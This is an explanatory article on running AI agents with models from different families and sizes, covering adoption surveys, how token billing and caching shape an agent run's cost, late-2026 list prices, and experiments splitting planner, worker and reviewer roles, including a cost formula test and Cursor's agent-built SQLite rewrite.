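# Mixing AI models from different families in one agent system: cost, availability, deployment and safety

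## What a mixed model stack is and how common it is

A mixed model stack, which some engineers call a heterogeneous model stack, is a single AI agent system that runs on two or more different models. Typically an expensive model plans the work or makes the final decision, cheaper models read, write or check, and a model from another company serves as a backup if the first does not respond. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) describes a simple version that Adobe runs, a marketing agent in which a cheaper model selects the background material for a request and a larger model then receives the prompt.

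### Tokens, tools and the agent loop

The models discussed here are large language models, programs that take in text and produce more text. Software first splits the text into tokens, each of which may be a common word, a piece of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. In English, a thousand tokens are roughly 750 words. Vendors charge by the million tokens, and they charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads.

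A context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once, including the instructions, the documents, the record of the work so far and the answer in progress. Anthropic lists a window of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, a model it released in September 2026 and has since replaced, and caps a single answer at 128,000 tokens. A model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the program around it must supply the relevant record with each call. The model can't use anything the program leaves out.

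A model cannot open a web page or send an email on its own. A developer therefore gives it descriptions of tools, such as a search engine and a page fetcher, and a format for calling them. When the model writes a tool's name and inputs in that format, it makes a tool call. Ordinary software then runs the tool and adds the result to the context.

An agent works in a loop. The software sends the model the task and the record so far, the model writes a tool call, and the software runs the call and adds the result to the record. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or the software reaches a limit on the number of steps. Because the record is text, the model can change from one turn to the next, as long as the new model can read the record and write tool calls in the expected format.

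Most agents in commercial use follow a more predictable path than this description suggests. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in use or in pilot for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), and 16 of the teams had set the sequence of steps in advance. In their wider survey, 68% of deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. A fixed sequence suits mixing models fairly well because the developer knows beforehand which steps are hard and which are routine.

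### Sizes, families and clouds

Vendors sell models in several sizes because more capable models need more computation. A model consists of parameters, which are numbers set during training, and a model with more of them generally does more arithmetic for every token. It therefore costs more to run and tends to answer more slowly. Plenty of work, such as sorting incoming mail by subject, does not need a large model. Selling several sizes lets a vendor compete on price for that work and still offer a model for the hardest tasks.

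The leading vendors seldom publish parameter counts, so in practice a model's "size" means its place on the price list. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, offers Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. Sol costs a quarter as much per token, according to the prices in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's *Models overview* advises customers to start with Claude Opus 5.5 and move up to Claude Fable 5.2 for demanding reasoning and long agent runs, or when Opus falls short in their own tests. Anthropic's *Choosing the right Claude model*, a guide to an earlier generation, warns that people who give Opus a task the smaller Haiku could handle waste their usage allowance.

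Astra and Sol belong to the same model family, a group of models from one developer that share a lineage of data, training and design. Claude, GPT, Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen are all families. Many Qwen models are open-weight, so anyone can download the parameters and run the model on their own or rented hardware. Claude models are closed, so customers can use them only through servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners run.

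When a company says that it "uses several models", it may mean any of three arrangements, and they solve different problems.

An agent system may use several sizes of model from one family, such as OpenAI's Astra for planning and Sol for reading. This lowers costs but does little for reliability, since a problem at OpenAI could stop both models at once, and models with similar training may well share the same weaknesses.

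A company may use models from several families in one agent system, for example Claude to write and GPT to check. It can get two families from one vendor, since Google sells both Claude and its own Gemini through its cloud. Mixing families gives the company models that were trained differently, but it protects against an outage only if the suppliers are also separate.

A company may also buy one model through several clouds. Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI both sell Claude, as does Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, the two clouds offer Claude models from Sonnet 4.5 onward through a global endpoint, which sends requests wherever there is capacity, and a regional one, which keeps the data within a chosen geography. The buyer gets a choice of servers, contracts and jurisdictions, but the model is the same and makes the same mistakes. This is therefore not a mixed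 stack, although people often count it as one.

### Forty web pages and one recommendation

Suppose a town library wants to replace its catalogue software. A librarian asks an agent to research the market, read 40 web pages and recommend a product. The pages include vendors' descriptions, price lists, reviews by other libraries and forum threads. If each page is 5,000 tokens, they total 200,000 tokens, a fifth of a one-million-token context window. A single strong model could do the entire job: decide what to look for, search, read, compare and write two pages of advice.

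There are five places where a second model can enter.

1. Reading. A small model reads each page and writes a note of perhaps 300 tokens. The strong model then works from 12,000 tokens of notes and never sees the 200,000 tokens of web pages. The small model is the reading model here and the strong one the deciding model.
2. Planning. A strong model turns the librarian's request into definite questions (can the product import the old records? what does support cost after the first year?) and leaves the legwork to another model.
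3. Carrying out. A cheaper model, the worker, follows the plan. It runs the searches, opens the pages and fills in a comparison table.
4. Checking. When a draft exists, a reviewing model compares its claims with the pages. The reviewer may come from a different family than the writer.
5. Standing by. If the strong model's supplier does not respond, the software sends the same request to another vendor's model. Engineers call this automatic switch failover.

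These roles can be divided among models in any combination. The library could have Claude plan and decide, GPT-6.2 Sol search and read, and Gemini check the draft and serve as the backup. It could also change the model in just one role. The reading role deserves the most attention because nearly all the raw text passes through it, so it accounts for much of the possible saving and much of the danger. The deciding model has only the notes to work from, and if a page contains a planted instruction (a prompt injection), the reading model is the first to process it.

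### Why teams do it

The most obvious reason to mix models is cost, since a small model can do routine steps for a fraction of a strong model's price. A second supplier also lets an agent keep working when the first is down. Sometimes a law, contract or company policy forbids sending certain data to an outside vendor, so that part of the work has to run on an open-weight model in-house. Model families also differ in what they do well, which a16z (2025), the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found to be the main reason large companies buy models from several vendors. Finally, a team may want independent checking, hoping that a reviewer model with different training will catch errors that the writer model misses.

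The practitioners Pan and colleagues interviewed gave somewhat different reasons for mixing models. They cited cost and the need for different kinds of model, as when a voice agent pairs a language model with speech software or a chemistry agent pairs a specialist model with a general one, but not independent checking. At least one team mixed models out of necessity more than by design, keeping an old model running beside its replacement because its prompts and tests depended on the old model's behavior and the newer one broke the workflow. Cost may also matter less than one would expect. Teams choosing a model told the researchers that running costs were negligible next to the wages of the nurses or senior engineers whose time the agent saved, so they took the strongest model they could get. Running costs matter more at high volume, and one team that maintained infrastructure had moved to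 a fine-tuned open model for that reason.

### How common it is

Most of the available numbers come from firms with a stake in the results. The most widely circulated figure, that 81% of large companies now use three or more model families, comes from *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), published in January 2026 by a16z, which the article states is an investor in OpenAI. Dataiku sells a platform for connecting and governing AI models, and commissioned the polling company Harris to survey chief information officers for *The 7 Career-Making AI Decisions for CIOs in 2026* (2026). Box sells cloud storage with AI features and also hired Harris; *Agentic AI is here* (2026) describes the survey method, and *Change* (2026) reports the answers about models. F5 sells products that direct and protect network traffic, including AI traffic,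 and its *2026 State of Application Strategy Report* (2026) concludes that companies with many models need such products.

Pan and colleagues differ somewhat because most of them work at universities. Some work at IBM or the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, though, and the project received gifts from Google, Amazon, IBM and other companies.

| Survey | Who answered | What the question counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
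| Wang and colleagues | 100 senior executives at Global 2000 companies with revenue of at least $500 million | Model families in testing or production | 81% have three or more, up from 68% less than a year earlier |
| Dataiku | 600 chief information officers in nine countries, at companies with revenue of at least $500 million, December 2025 to January 2026 | Model providers they expect to rely on in 2026 | 81% expect two or more |
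| Box | 1,640 IT professionals in four countries, at companies with at least 100 employees, April to May 2026 | Opinion on the best way to scale AI | 44% favor several models, 23% standardize on one, 32% say it depends |
| F5 | More than 1,100 IT decision makers, three quarters of them at organizations with revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion | Chaining or orchestrating several models | 52% do so |
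| Pan and colleagues | Builders of 86 deployed agents, of whom 22 answered this question, July to October 2025 | Distinct models inside one agent | 59% have more than one |

The two 81% figures match by coincidence, since they measure different things. Dataiku's is an expectation about two or more providers, while a16z's covers three or more model families and includes those a company is only testing. In the same a16z survey, 44% of companies had Anthropic's models in production, but over 63% were either testing them or using them in production. The share of companies with three families in production is therefore probably well below 81%. The a16z sample also wasn't random. a16z acknowledges that companies further along with AI may be over-represented, and even a random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about eight points either way.

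Box's report also compares an average of 3.3 AI tools in 2026 with 2.3 model providers in 2025 and calls this an acceleration. The two figures count different things, because the tools include products such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. Box itself describes comparisons between its two surveys as "directional at best". The finding that 68% of respondents worry about being locked into one model or provider is more reliable, though it measures their concern rather than what they do about it.

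A larger problem is that the 81% includes companies that use several models without ever combining them. A company's customer service department might use GPT, for example, while its programmers use Claude. Wang and colleagues found roughly this pattern across the market, with OpenAI ahead in chatbots and customer support and Anthropic ahead in software development. Upwork, the freelance marketplace, divides its models by task. Marshall reports that it uses smaller tuned models for repeated jobs, such as matching freelancers to clients, and larger ones for open-ended work. Other companies replace one model with another over time. Among Dataiku's respondents, 55% had switched models at least once, and in an October 2026 survey by the news site VentureBeat, 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a live system within the past year.

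Traffic through intermediaries is similarly ambiguous. OpenRouter, a service that gives customers one connection to many vendors' models, had 8 million users and 400 models in May 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*. The five most popular models on it in August were all open, whereas 17 of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed a year earlier relied on closed models. But OpenRouter's customers are a different group from those teams, and none of its figures measures how many customers send one job to two models.

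Only the last two rows of the table are of much use for judging how common mixing is within a single system. F5's 52% comes from the largest sample, but it is uncertain how respondents understood the question. Little more than a third of them reported using prompt engineering or prompt templates, which almost anyone who builds on a language model has to do. F5 also describes its average of seven models inconsistently. In the summary they are "in production", but in the body of the report they are models that organizations are operating or actively evaluating.

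Pan and colleagues asked the right question, but their sample was small. Their 59% represents 13 of 22 agents, with an uncertainty of about twenty points in either direction. The interviews gave a similar result, with 10 of the 20 teams combining models. A fair guess is therefore that about half of deployed agents combined models in late 2025. But that count includes the voice agent with its speech software and the team keeping an old model running alongside a new one, and it doesn't distinguish using two sizes of Claude from pairing Claude with GPT. No survey in the table establishes how many agents mix model families.

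## What an agent run costs and what a cheaper model saves

Most of the tokens billed in an agent run are text the model has already read, because the software resends the instructions, the tool descriptions and the growing record of the run at every step. If a web page enters the record at step 3 of a 40-step run, the model reads it 38 times.

### Why input dominates the bill

Suppose the instructions and tool descriptions take up *P* tokens and each step adds *a* tokens to the record. Over *n* steps the model reads

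*nP* + *a* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens in total. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so an agent that takes twice as many steps reads up to four times as much. Its writing only doubles. An output token usually costs about five times as much as an input token, but a long run has far fewer of them.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured this on programming work. Eight models attempted each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified four times, about 16,000 runs in all, using the same agent program, OpenHands. The benchmark consists of real bug reports from GitHub that come with the project's code and tests for the fix. An average run used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn conversation about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single question about what a piece of code does. Most of the difference was input. Part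 of the difference arises because repairing a bug in a large project is more work than answering a question about one. Bai and colleagues call the growth in input exponential, but it is quadratic if each step adds a similar amount of text, as in the formula above.

They also broke down the bill for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The largest item in every phase of the work was text the model had already read, which Anthropic billed at a steep discount. This rereading cost more in total than the model's output, even though each output token cost dozens of times as much as a discounted token.

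Nobody can predict the cost of a run very precisely. When a model attempted the same problem four times, the most expensive attempt used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest on average, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest attempt to the next cheapest and then leveled off, and in the expensive attempts the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. Experts' difficulty ratings predicted cost only weakly. Of the tasks they expected to take a programmer under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task in the group rated at over an hour. The models' predictions of their own token use were consistently too low and had a correlation of at most 0.39 with the real figures. However, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that a cheap trial can predict the cost of a new task and that describing some tasks more carefully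 substantially reduces token use.

How much a cheaper model saves depends partly on how many tokens it uses, and models differ widely in this. Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2, an open-weight Chinese model, each used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. Kimi-K2 used the most tokens of the eight models compared and solved the fewest problems. The ranking by token use was much the same on the 230 problems that all eight solved, so harder work doesn't explain the gap. On the 100 problems that none of them solved, Kimi-K2 used about two million more tokens than on the solved ones, while GPT-5 used less than half a million more. A model at half the price per token saves nothing if it needs twice the tokens, so models should be compared by the cost of a finished task.

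The eight models date from 2025, and their successors may rank differently. The token counts are more dependable than the dollar figures. For GPT-5, the study's formula charges discounted input at a fifth of the normal price, but the price quoted beside it is a tenth of normal.

### List prices in late 2026

The prices below, in dollars per million tokens, come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Google's price list and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. "Cached input" is text the vendor has recently processed for the same customer and model. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Luna only at a half-price rate for slower service, so its standard price comes from Willison's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026).

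| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | As of (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | November 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | November 13 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | November 13 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | November 21 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | November 21 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | October 7 |
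| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompts up to 200,000 tokens | $2.00 | $0.20 | $12.00 | October 11 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 | $0.03 | $2.50 | October 11 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight), off-peak | $0.66 | $0.022 | $1.98 | September 8 |

Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon cost $2 for input and $10 for output through November. Two guides from companies that sell to developers, Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026) and Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026), list a price increase for December 1. Morph lists the new prices as $4 and $20, which would match Opus 5.5. DeepSeek's prices double on weekdays during Chinese office hours.

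Prices per token are hard to compare because vendors split text into tokens differently. According to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, Haiku 5.5 uses about 30% more tokens than its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, for the same text. Willison measured about 25% more on one long prompt. The 90% price cut that Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5* is therefore closer to 87% for the same text.

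Long prompts can also cost more per token, and an agent's growing record can push it over the limit halfway through a job. Once a prompt to Haiku 5.5 exceeds 100,000 tokens, every token in it costs five times as much, including the cached ones. At that length, Haiku 5.5 is only about 35% cheaper than Haiku 4.5 for the same text. Luna's input price doubles at 272,000 tokens, as does the input price of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Opus 5.5 has no surcharge for long prompts.

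The reasoning a model writes before it answers counts as output, and the customer can usually set how much reasoning to allow. Willison asked Haiku 5.5 to draw a pelican on a bicycle at the lowest and highest reasoning settings. The drawing cost about 0.09 cents at the lowest setting and 3.4 cents at the highest, a 36-fold difference. That is almost as large as the 40-fold price difference between Opus and Haiku.

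### The bill for forty web pages

Suppose the 40 pages in the librarian's research are longer than expected, averaging 10,000 tokens each. Anthropic estimates about 2,500 tokens for an average web page and 25,000 for a large page of documentation, so an average of 10,000 is plausible for a mixture of product manuals, reviews and forum threads. The agent opens one page per step and keeps everything it has read.

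If Opus 5.5 does all the reading, it receives 10,000 tokens at the first step, 20,000 at the second and 400,000 at the last. The total is 8.2 million tokens, which cost $32.80 at $4 per million.

Prompt caching greatly reduces this cost. The vendor stores the results of processing a prompt and reuses them when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. This suits an agent's record because each step only adds to the end. If the software edits or shortens an earlier part of the record, it loses the cache from that point on. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to process new text and store it for five minutes. Reading it back costs a tenth of the input price on most Claude models and a twentieth on Opus 5.5.

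With caching, Opus processes and stores each page once, using 400,000 tokens at $5 per million, or $2.00. It reads back 7.8 million tokens at $0.20 per million, or $1.56, for a total of $3.56. At the more usual rate of a tenth, the total would be $5.12.

If Haiku 5.5 reads each page in a separate call and writes a 300-token note on it, reading the 400,000 tokens costs four cents and writing all the notes costs less than one cent. Opus then adds one note to its record at each step and reads 246,000 tokens over the whole run, which costs 98 cents without caching or 11 cents with it.

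Opus could also read each page once, in a separate call, and write the notes itself. Comparing this arrangement with the other two separates the effect of shorter text from that of a cheaper model.

| Arrangement | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Opus keeps all 40 pages in its record | $32.80 | $3.56 |
| Opus cuts each page to a note, then works from the notes | $2.82 | $1.95 |
| Haiku cuts each page to a note, then Opus works from the notes | $1.03 | $0.15 |

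Without caching, nearly all of the saving comes from shortening the text, which a team could do without adding a second model. With caching, having Opus write its own notes saves $1.61, and having Haiku write them instead saves a further $1.79. A team that pays full price for every token should turn on caching first, since that alone saves over $29 and Opus still receives every page. Haiku's notes then save at most another $3.41, but Opus has to rely on what they include, and how risky that is depends on how well small models summarize.

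If the list of pages is known beforehand, it is even simpler to have ordinary software fetch all 40 and send them to Opus in a single prompt, which costs $1.60 for input. This doesn't work when the agent has to read one page to decide which to open next.

The table's omissions matter most for the cheapest arrangement. It includes the cost of writing the notes but not Opus's reasoning and tool calls, which at 500 tokens per step would add 40 cents, more than twice the 15-cent bill. The job would then cost $3.96 without Haiku and $0.55 with it, so Haiku's help makes it about seven times cheaper instead of 23 times. The table also omits tool descriptions. Anthropic's set of browser tools takes up about 6,600 tokens in each request, or 264,000 over 40 steps, which is more than Opus reads in notes. Each web search costs a cent on top of the tokens. The figures also assume that Opus can cache even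 the short prompts at the start, that no more than five minutes pass between steps and that the agent succeeds the first time.

Vendors also give discounts for work that can wait. Anthropic charges half price for requests sent in a batch, and OpenAI takes 30% off if it can take up to two hours to answer and 40% off for up to eight. An agent can't wait hours at each of its 40 steps, but the note-taking calls don't depend on one another, so a team could send those as a batch.

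### Changing models in the middle of a run

In the library example, Haiku never receives Opus's record. Some systems instead pass the entire record to a cheaper model for a few easy steps and then pass it back, which can cost more than using the expensive model throughout.

A cache works only for the model that created it. It holds intermediate results that the model computed from the text using its own parameters, and a model with different parameters can't use them, even if it belongs to the same family. So the new model has to process the whole record from the beginning.

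Suppose Opus has built up a record of 80,000 tokens and the software gives the next five steps to Haiku. If each step produces 500 tokens of output, Haiku can process the record and complete all five for about 1.5 cents. Opus would have cost about 13 cents, so the switch saves nearly 12 cents. But if the five steps take longer than five minutes, Opus's cache expires. When Opus resumes, processing and storing the 80,000 tokens again costs 40 cents, while reading them from the cache would have cost less than two cents. The lost cache therefore adds about 38 cents, more than three times what the switch saved.

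Paying for Anthropic's one-hour cache doesn't solve the problem, because writing to it costs twice the input price, which adds 24 cents for a record of this size. Timing is less of a problem with OpenAI, whose cheaper cache lasts 30 minutes and costs the same 1.25 times the input price to write. With either provider, it is usually cheaper to keep the main record with one model and send the small model only the text it needs, as when Haiku received the web pages.

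Switching to another vendor late in a run can cost even more. Sending the library agent's final 400,000-token record to GPT-6.2 Astra would cost roughly $3.20, almost as much as the entire cached run on Opus. That may be worth paying to finish the job during an outage, but it would make little sense as a way to save money.

### Budgets and price cuts

A few dollars per run can add up quickly across a large company. In May, Fortune (2026) cited reports that Uber had used up its entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, after encouraging staff with an internal leaderboard ranking teams by AI use. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was "very hard to draw a line" from that usage to more useful features for customers. A spokesperson then confirmed to Bloomberg that the company had set a limit of $1,500 a month per employee for each AI coding tool (*Uber Caps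 Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, 2026). At Opus 5.5's later prices, $1,500 would pay for about 420 of the library runs with caching, or 45 without.

The overrun may reflect a poor forecast more than waste. Willison (2026) pointed out in *3rd June 2026* that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have known how popular coding agents would become. The public accounts don't give the size of the budget or show that cheaper models would have kept Uber within it. They do suggest that running costs can become a concern even when the users are well-paid engineers. Some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed considered those costs negligible compared with such engineers' wages.

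Prices have fallen since then, most of all for small models. On July 30 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its smallest current model, by 80% to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, and cut the price of the mid-sized Terra by 20%. OpenAI gave engineering improvements as a reason. *30th July 2026* (Willison, 2026) quotes its statement that better code for its processors had lowered the cost of running the models by 20%. That saving is much smaller than Luna's 80% price cut, so competition presumably played a part too. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) pointed to cheap Chinese open-weight models and customers' growing interest in price. Willison moved one of his own agents from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to Luna on the day of the cut.

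In August OpenAI temporarily cut the price of Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, by 20% for input and a third for output, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). In September it priced input for GPT-6 Luna at half the rate of the earlier Luna, and in October Haiku 5.5 matched that price. Prices fell more slowly for the strongest models. Claude Opus 5.5 is only 20% cheaper than Opus 4.8, which cost $5 for input and $25 for output, but the price of cached input on Opus fell by 60%, from $0.50 to $0.20.

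With these changes, input to Anthropic's Opus model costs 40 times as much as input to Haiku, up from 5 times, so using a small model as the reader saves a larger share of a smaller bill. With Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5, the library job would have cost about $6.40 with Opus reading everything and $0.65 with Haiku taking notes, assuming caching in both cases and the same token counts. Those two setups now cost $3.56 and $0.15. The share saved has risen from 90% to 96%, but the amount saved has dropped from $5.75 to $3.41. That hardly justifies building and testing a second step for a library that runs the job once, but a company that runs it 10,000 times a month would save about $34,000 a month.

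Some prices have gone up. DeepSeek used to charge $0.435 per million input tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens for V4-Pro. By September, the model's output price had more than doubled off-peak and more than quadrupled at peak hours, and its cached-input price had risen at least sixfold. Even DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash, at $0.22 for input and $0.66 for output off-peak, now costs more than Luna or Haiku 5.5 on prompts under 100,000 tokens. A team can therefore no longer assume that a hosted open-weight model is the cheapest model for reading. Google has announced that the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash will double on January 1, 2027.

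## Giving each role its own model

In the library example, a small model saved money partly because its notes were much shorter than the web pages. Dividing a job among several roles usually increases the amount of text, because each model has to read the task and the previous model's output, and the system produces plans and reviews that a single model would skip. Using cheaper models in some roles therefore lowers the total cost only if it saves more than the extra text costs.

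### Planner, worker and reviewer

Suppose the library has chosen its new catalogue software and needs a program to convert the old records. A system with three roles would work roughly like this:

1. The planner reads the request, some sample records and the documentation for the new format. It writes a plan that settles which old field becomes which new one, what to do with records that have no author, and which tests the program must pass.
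2. Ordinary software divides the plan into tasks and gives each one to a worker, along with the files it needs. The worker writes code, runs it and corrects it in the usual agent loop until it has something to submit.
3. The reviewer compares the submitted code with the plan. It approves the code, returns it with a list of faults or, in some systems, corrects it directly.
4. The software sends rejected code back to the worker, usually for a limited number of rounds, and then puts the accepted pieces together.

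Each role has its own instructions and its own record, so a developer can change the model in one role without changing the others. The worker uses most of the tokens. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of planners and workers in five fields, including finance, medicine and programming. The worker typically cost six times as much as the planner. It read about 200 times as many tokens as the planner wrote, and most of the tokens it read were tool results.

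Those figures favor a strong planner and a cheap worker. Researchers have tested both this arrangement and the reverse, in which a cheap model drafts the plan and a strong one writes the code.

### When a split pays for itself

Zettl and Gosmar (2026), in *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend*, derive the conditions under which such a pipeline costs less than one call to the strong model. They start with output tokens alone. Suppose the pipeline writes α times as many tokens as the single call, the small model writes a share *f* of them, and the small model's price per token is *r* times the strong model's. If the single call costs 1, the pipeline costs

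α × [(1 − *f*) + *f* × *r*]

Multiplying this out gives α − α × *f* × (1 − *r*), which is less than 1 when α × *f* × (1 − *r*) is greater than α − 1. The pipeline is therefore cheaper when

*f* > (α − 1) / (α × (1 − *r*))

Zettl and Gosmar call α − 1 the decomposition tax because it is the extra text that comes from dividing the work. The heterogeneity dividend, α × *f* × (1 − *r*), is the saving from the small model's lower price.

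Even if the small model writes everything, the pipeline costs α × *r*, so no division of the work can save money when α is 1/*r* or more. If the small model is half the price, for example, a pipeline that doubles the number of tokens will never cost less than the single call. Haiku 5.5 costs a fortieth as much as Opus 5.5, so for that pair the limit is a 40-fold increase in tokens, which hardly any pipeline would reach.

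If Opus 5.5 could write a program in 1,000 tokens, for 2 cents, and a pipeline with Haiku writes 3,000 tokens in all, α is 3 and the threshold is 2 / (3 × 0.975), or 68%. If Haiku writes 70% of the tokens (2,100), Opus's 900 cost 1.8 cents and Haiku's cost 0.1 cents, for a total of 1.9 cents, slightly less than Opus alone. If Haiku writes only 60% (1,800), the pipeline costs 2.5 cents, which is more than Opus alone. The threshold was 83% with Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5, because Opus cost only five times as much per token as Haiku.

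Further price cuts for small models won't lower the threshold much, because a split saves money only if the strong model writes fewer tokens than it would alone. In this example, Haiku would have to write two thirds of the tokens even if it were free.

Zettl and Gosmar apply the same calculation to input tokens, then weight the input and output results by their shares of the single call's cost. They expect input to grow faster than output because every role must reread the task. That is true of a short job that one call can finish, but in a long run a single agent rereads its whole record at every step. Dividing a 40-step run among four agents that take ten steps each keeps the records short and cuts input by nearly three quarters, before counting the plan and the agents' reports to one another. α for input could then be less than 1, and the split could save money even with the same model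 in every role.

The calculation so far assumes that the small model succeeds. Let *q* be the chance that somebody has to redo a step the small model did, and let κ be the total cost of such a step relative to giving it to the strong model in the first place. The expected cost of the pipeline becomes

α × [(1 − *f*) + *f* × *r* × (1 − *q*) + *f* × *q* × κ]

If the only extra expense is the wasted attempt, κ is 1 + *r* and the threshold simplifies to (α − 1) / (α × (1 − *r* − *q*)). In the example, a failure rate of 10% raises the share that Haiku must write from 68% to 76%, and a rate of 20% raises it to 86%. Above 31%, the pipeline can't save money. Zettl and Gosmar say that with a half-price model and a wasted attempt, failures in about one step in three cancel the savings. That is correct if a redone step costs twice as much as using the strong model from the start. If only the cheap attempt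 is lost, the savings disappear when half the steps fail.

The formula counts only the failures that someone notices. The others make the result worse without adding to the bill.

### A test on 135 programming tasks

In October 2026 Zettl and Gosmar tested their formula on short programming tasks from two public benchmarks. Fifty tasks asked for a single function and 85 asked for a class, which groups several functions that share data. They tried six arrangements of Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 and ran each three times on every task, 2,430 runs in total. A run counted as solved only if the code passed all the tests. In the mixed pipeline, Haiku planned, Opus wrote the code, and Haiku reviewed it and could change it before grading.

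| Arrangement | Cost (one Opus call = 1) | Time (one Opus call = 1) | Functions solved | Classes solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call to Opus | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 90.2% |
| Opus in all three roles | 3.22 | 3.24 | 100% | 87.8% |
| Haiku plans and reviews, Opus codes | 1.27 | 2.60 | 100% | 77.3% |
| One call to Haiku | 0.04 | 0.79 | 98.7% | 52.5% |

The other two arrangements were a second all-Opus pipeline with simpler connections and a router that picked one model for each task.

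The mixed pipeline cost 61% less than the pipeline with Opus in every role, but 27% more than calling Opus once. It also solved a smaller share of the tasks than the single call, by 8.1 percentage points over both kinds of task, give or take about four points. A company already running the all-Opus pipeline would save more, and solve more tasks, by switching to single Opus calls than by switching to the mixed pipeline.

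All the lost accuracy was on the classes. Haiku, which did the final review, may have broken code that Opus had got right, or Opus may have followed a poor plan from Haiku. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but a version in which Haiku planned and Opus reviewed would have helped.

The formula had suggested a better result. Haiku wrote 74% of the mixed pipeline's output, more than the 68% it needed if α was the same as in the all-Opus pipeline. For a fuller forecast, Zettl and Gosmar took the input and output token counts from the all-Opus pipeline and applied Haiku's prices to the planner and reviewer. That gave a cost of 1.02 times the single call, but the actual cost was 1.27 times.

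They attribute the miss to Haiku's tendency to reason at length. Reasoning made up 38% of the output in the mixed pipeline, compared with 22% in the all-Opus one, and α rose from 2.95 to 4.10. With α at 4.10, Haiku would have needed to write 78% of the tokens. Anyone using the formula therefore has to measure α with the models they intend to use.

Haiku's own tokens cost too little to explain most of the forecast error, though. Its two roles made up only 7% of the mixed pipeline's cost, or about 0.09 on the scale where a single Opus call costs 1, whereas the forecast was off by 0.25. Most of the difference must have come from Opus, which evidently read or wrote more when it worked from Haiku's plan than when it worked from its own. Splitting the roles didn't reduce Opus's work, because it still wrote the whole program. Its coding step alone cost about 1.18, so a cheaper planner or reviewer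 could not have brought the pipeline's cost below that of a single Opus call.

These tasks left little room for any pipeline to help. A function with a full description needs little planning, and a reviewer has little to add when Opus alone solves over 90% of the tasks. Zettl and Gosmar leave open whether the results would differ on longer or vaguer tasks. They also take part in the group that develops the Open Floor Protocol, which passed messages between the models, but their report on pipelines was unfavorable. The protocol added only about 7 milliseconds per handoff. On these tasks, Zettl and Gosmar see more promise in choosing one model for each whole task.

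### Cursor's rebuild of SQLite

An experiment on a much larger job seems to show the opposite. Cursor makes a programming tool built around AI agents. In July 2026 it had large groups of agents write a new version of SQLite, a widely used database engine, in the programming language Rust. Lin describes the setup in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. The agents had SQLite's 835-page manual but no access to the internet, the original source code or its tests. Cursor then graded the results on a test suite the agents didn't know about, sqllogictest, which contains millions of database queries with known answers.

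In Cursor's system, planners divide the goal into parts, and other planners may divide those parts further until each is small enough for a worker. No agent both plans and writes code. Lin thinks this separation helps mainly by keeping each agent's context short. A single agent on a long job has to keep both the overall design and the current detail in context, and tends to lose track of one or the other.

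Cursor tried four combinations of models. After four hours, they had passed between 73% and 85% of the test suite, and all four eventually reached 100%. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives the costs from Cursor's chart.

| Planner | Worker | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
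| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run and over 90% in most. In the cheapest run, the Composer workers cost $411, and Opus used a small fraction of the tokens but accounted for about two thirds of the bill. When GPT-5.5 filled both roles, the workers cost $9,373. Lin concludes that only a few moments in a large job need the best available model, and that cheaper models can follow the detailed instructions that model writes.

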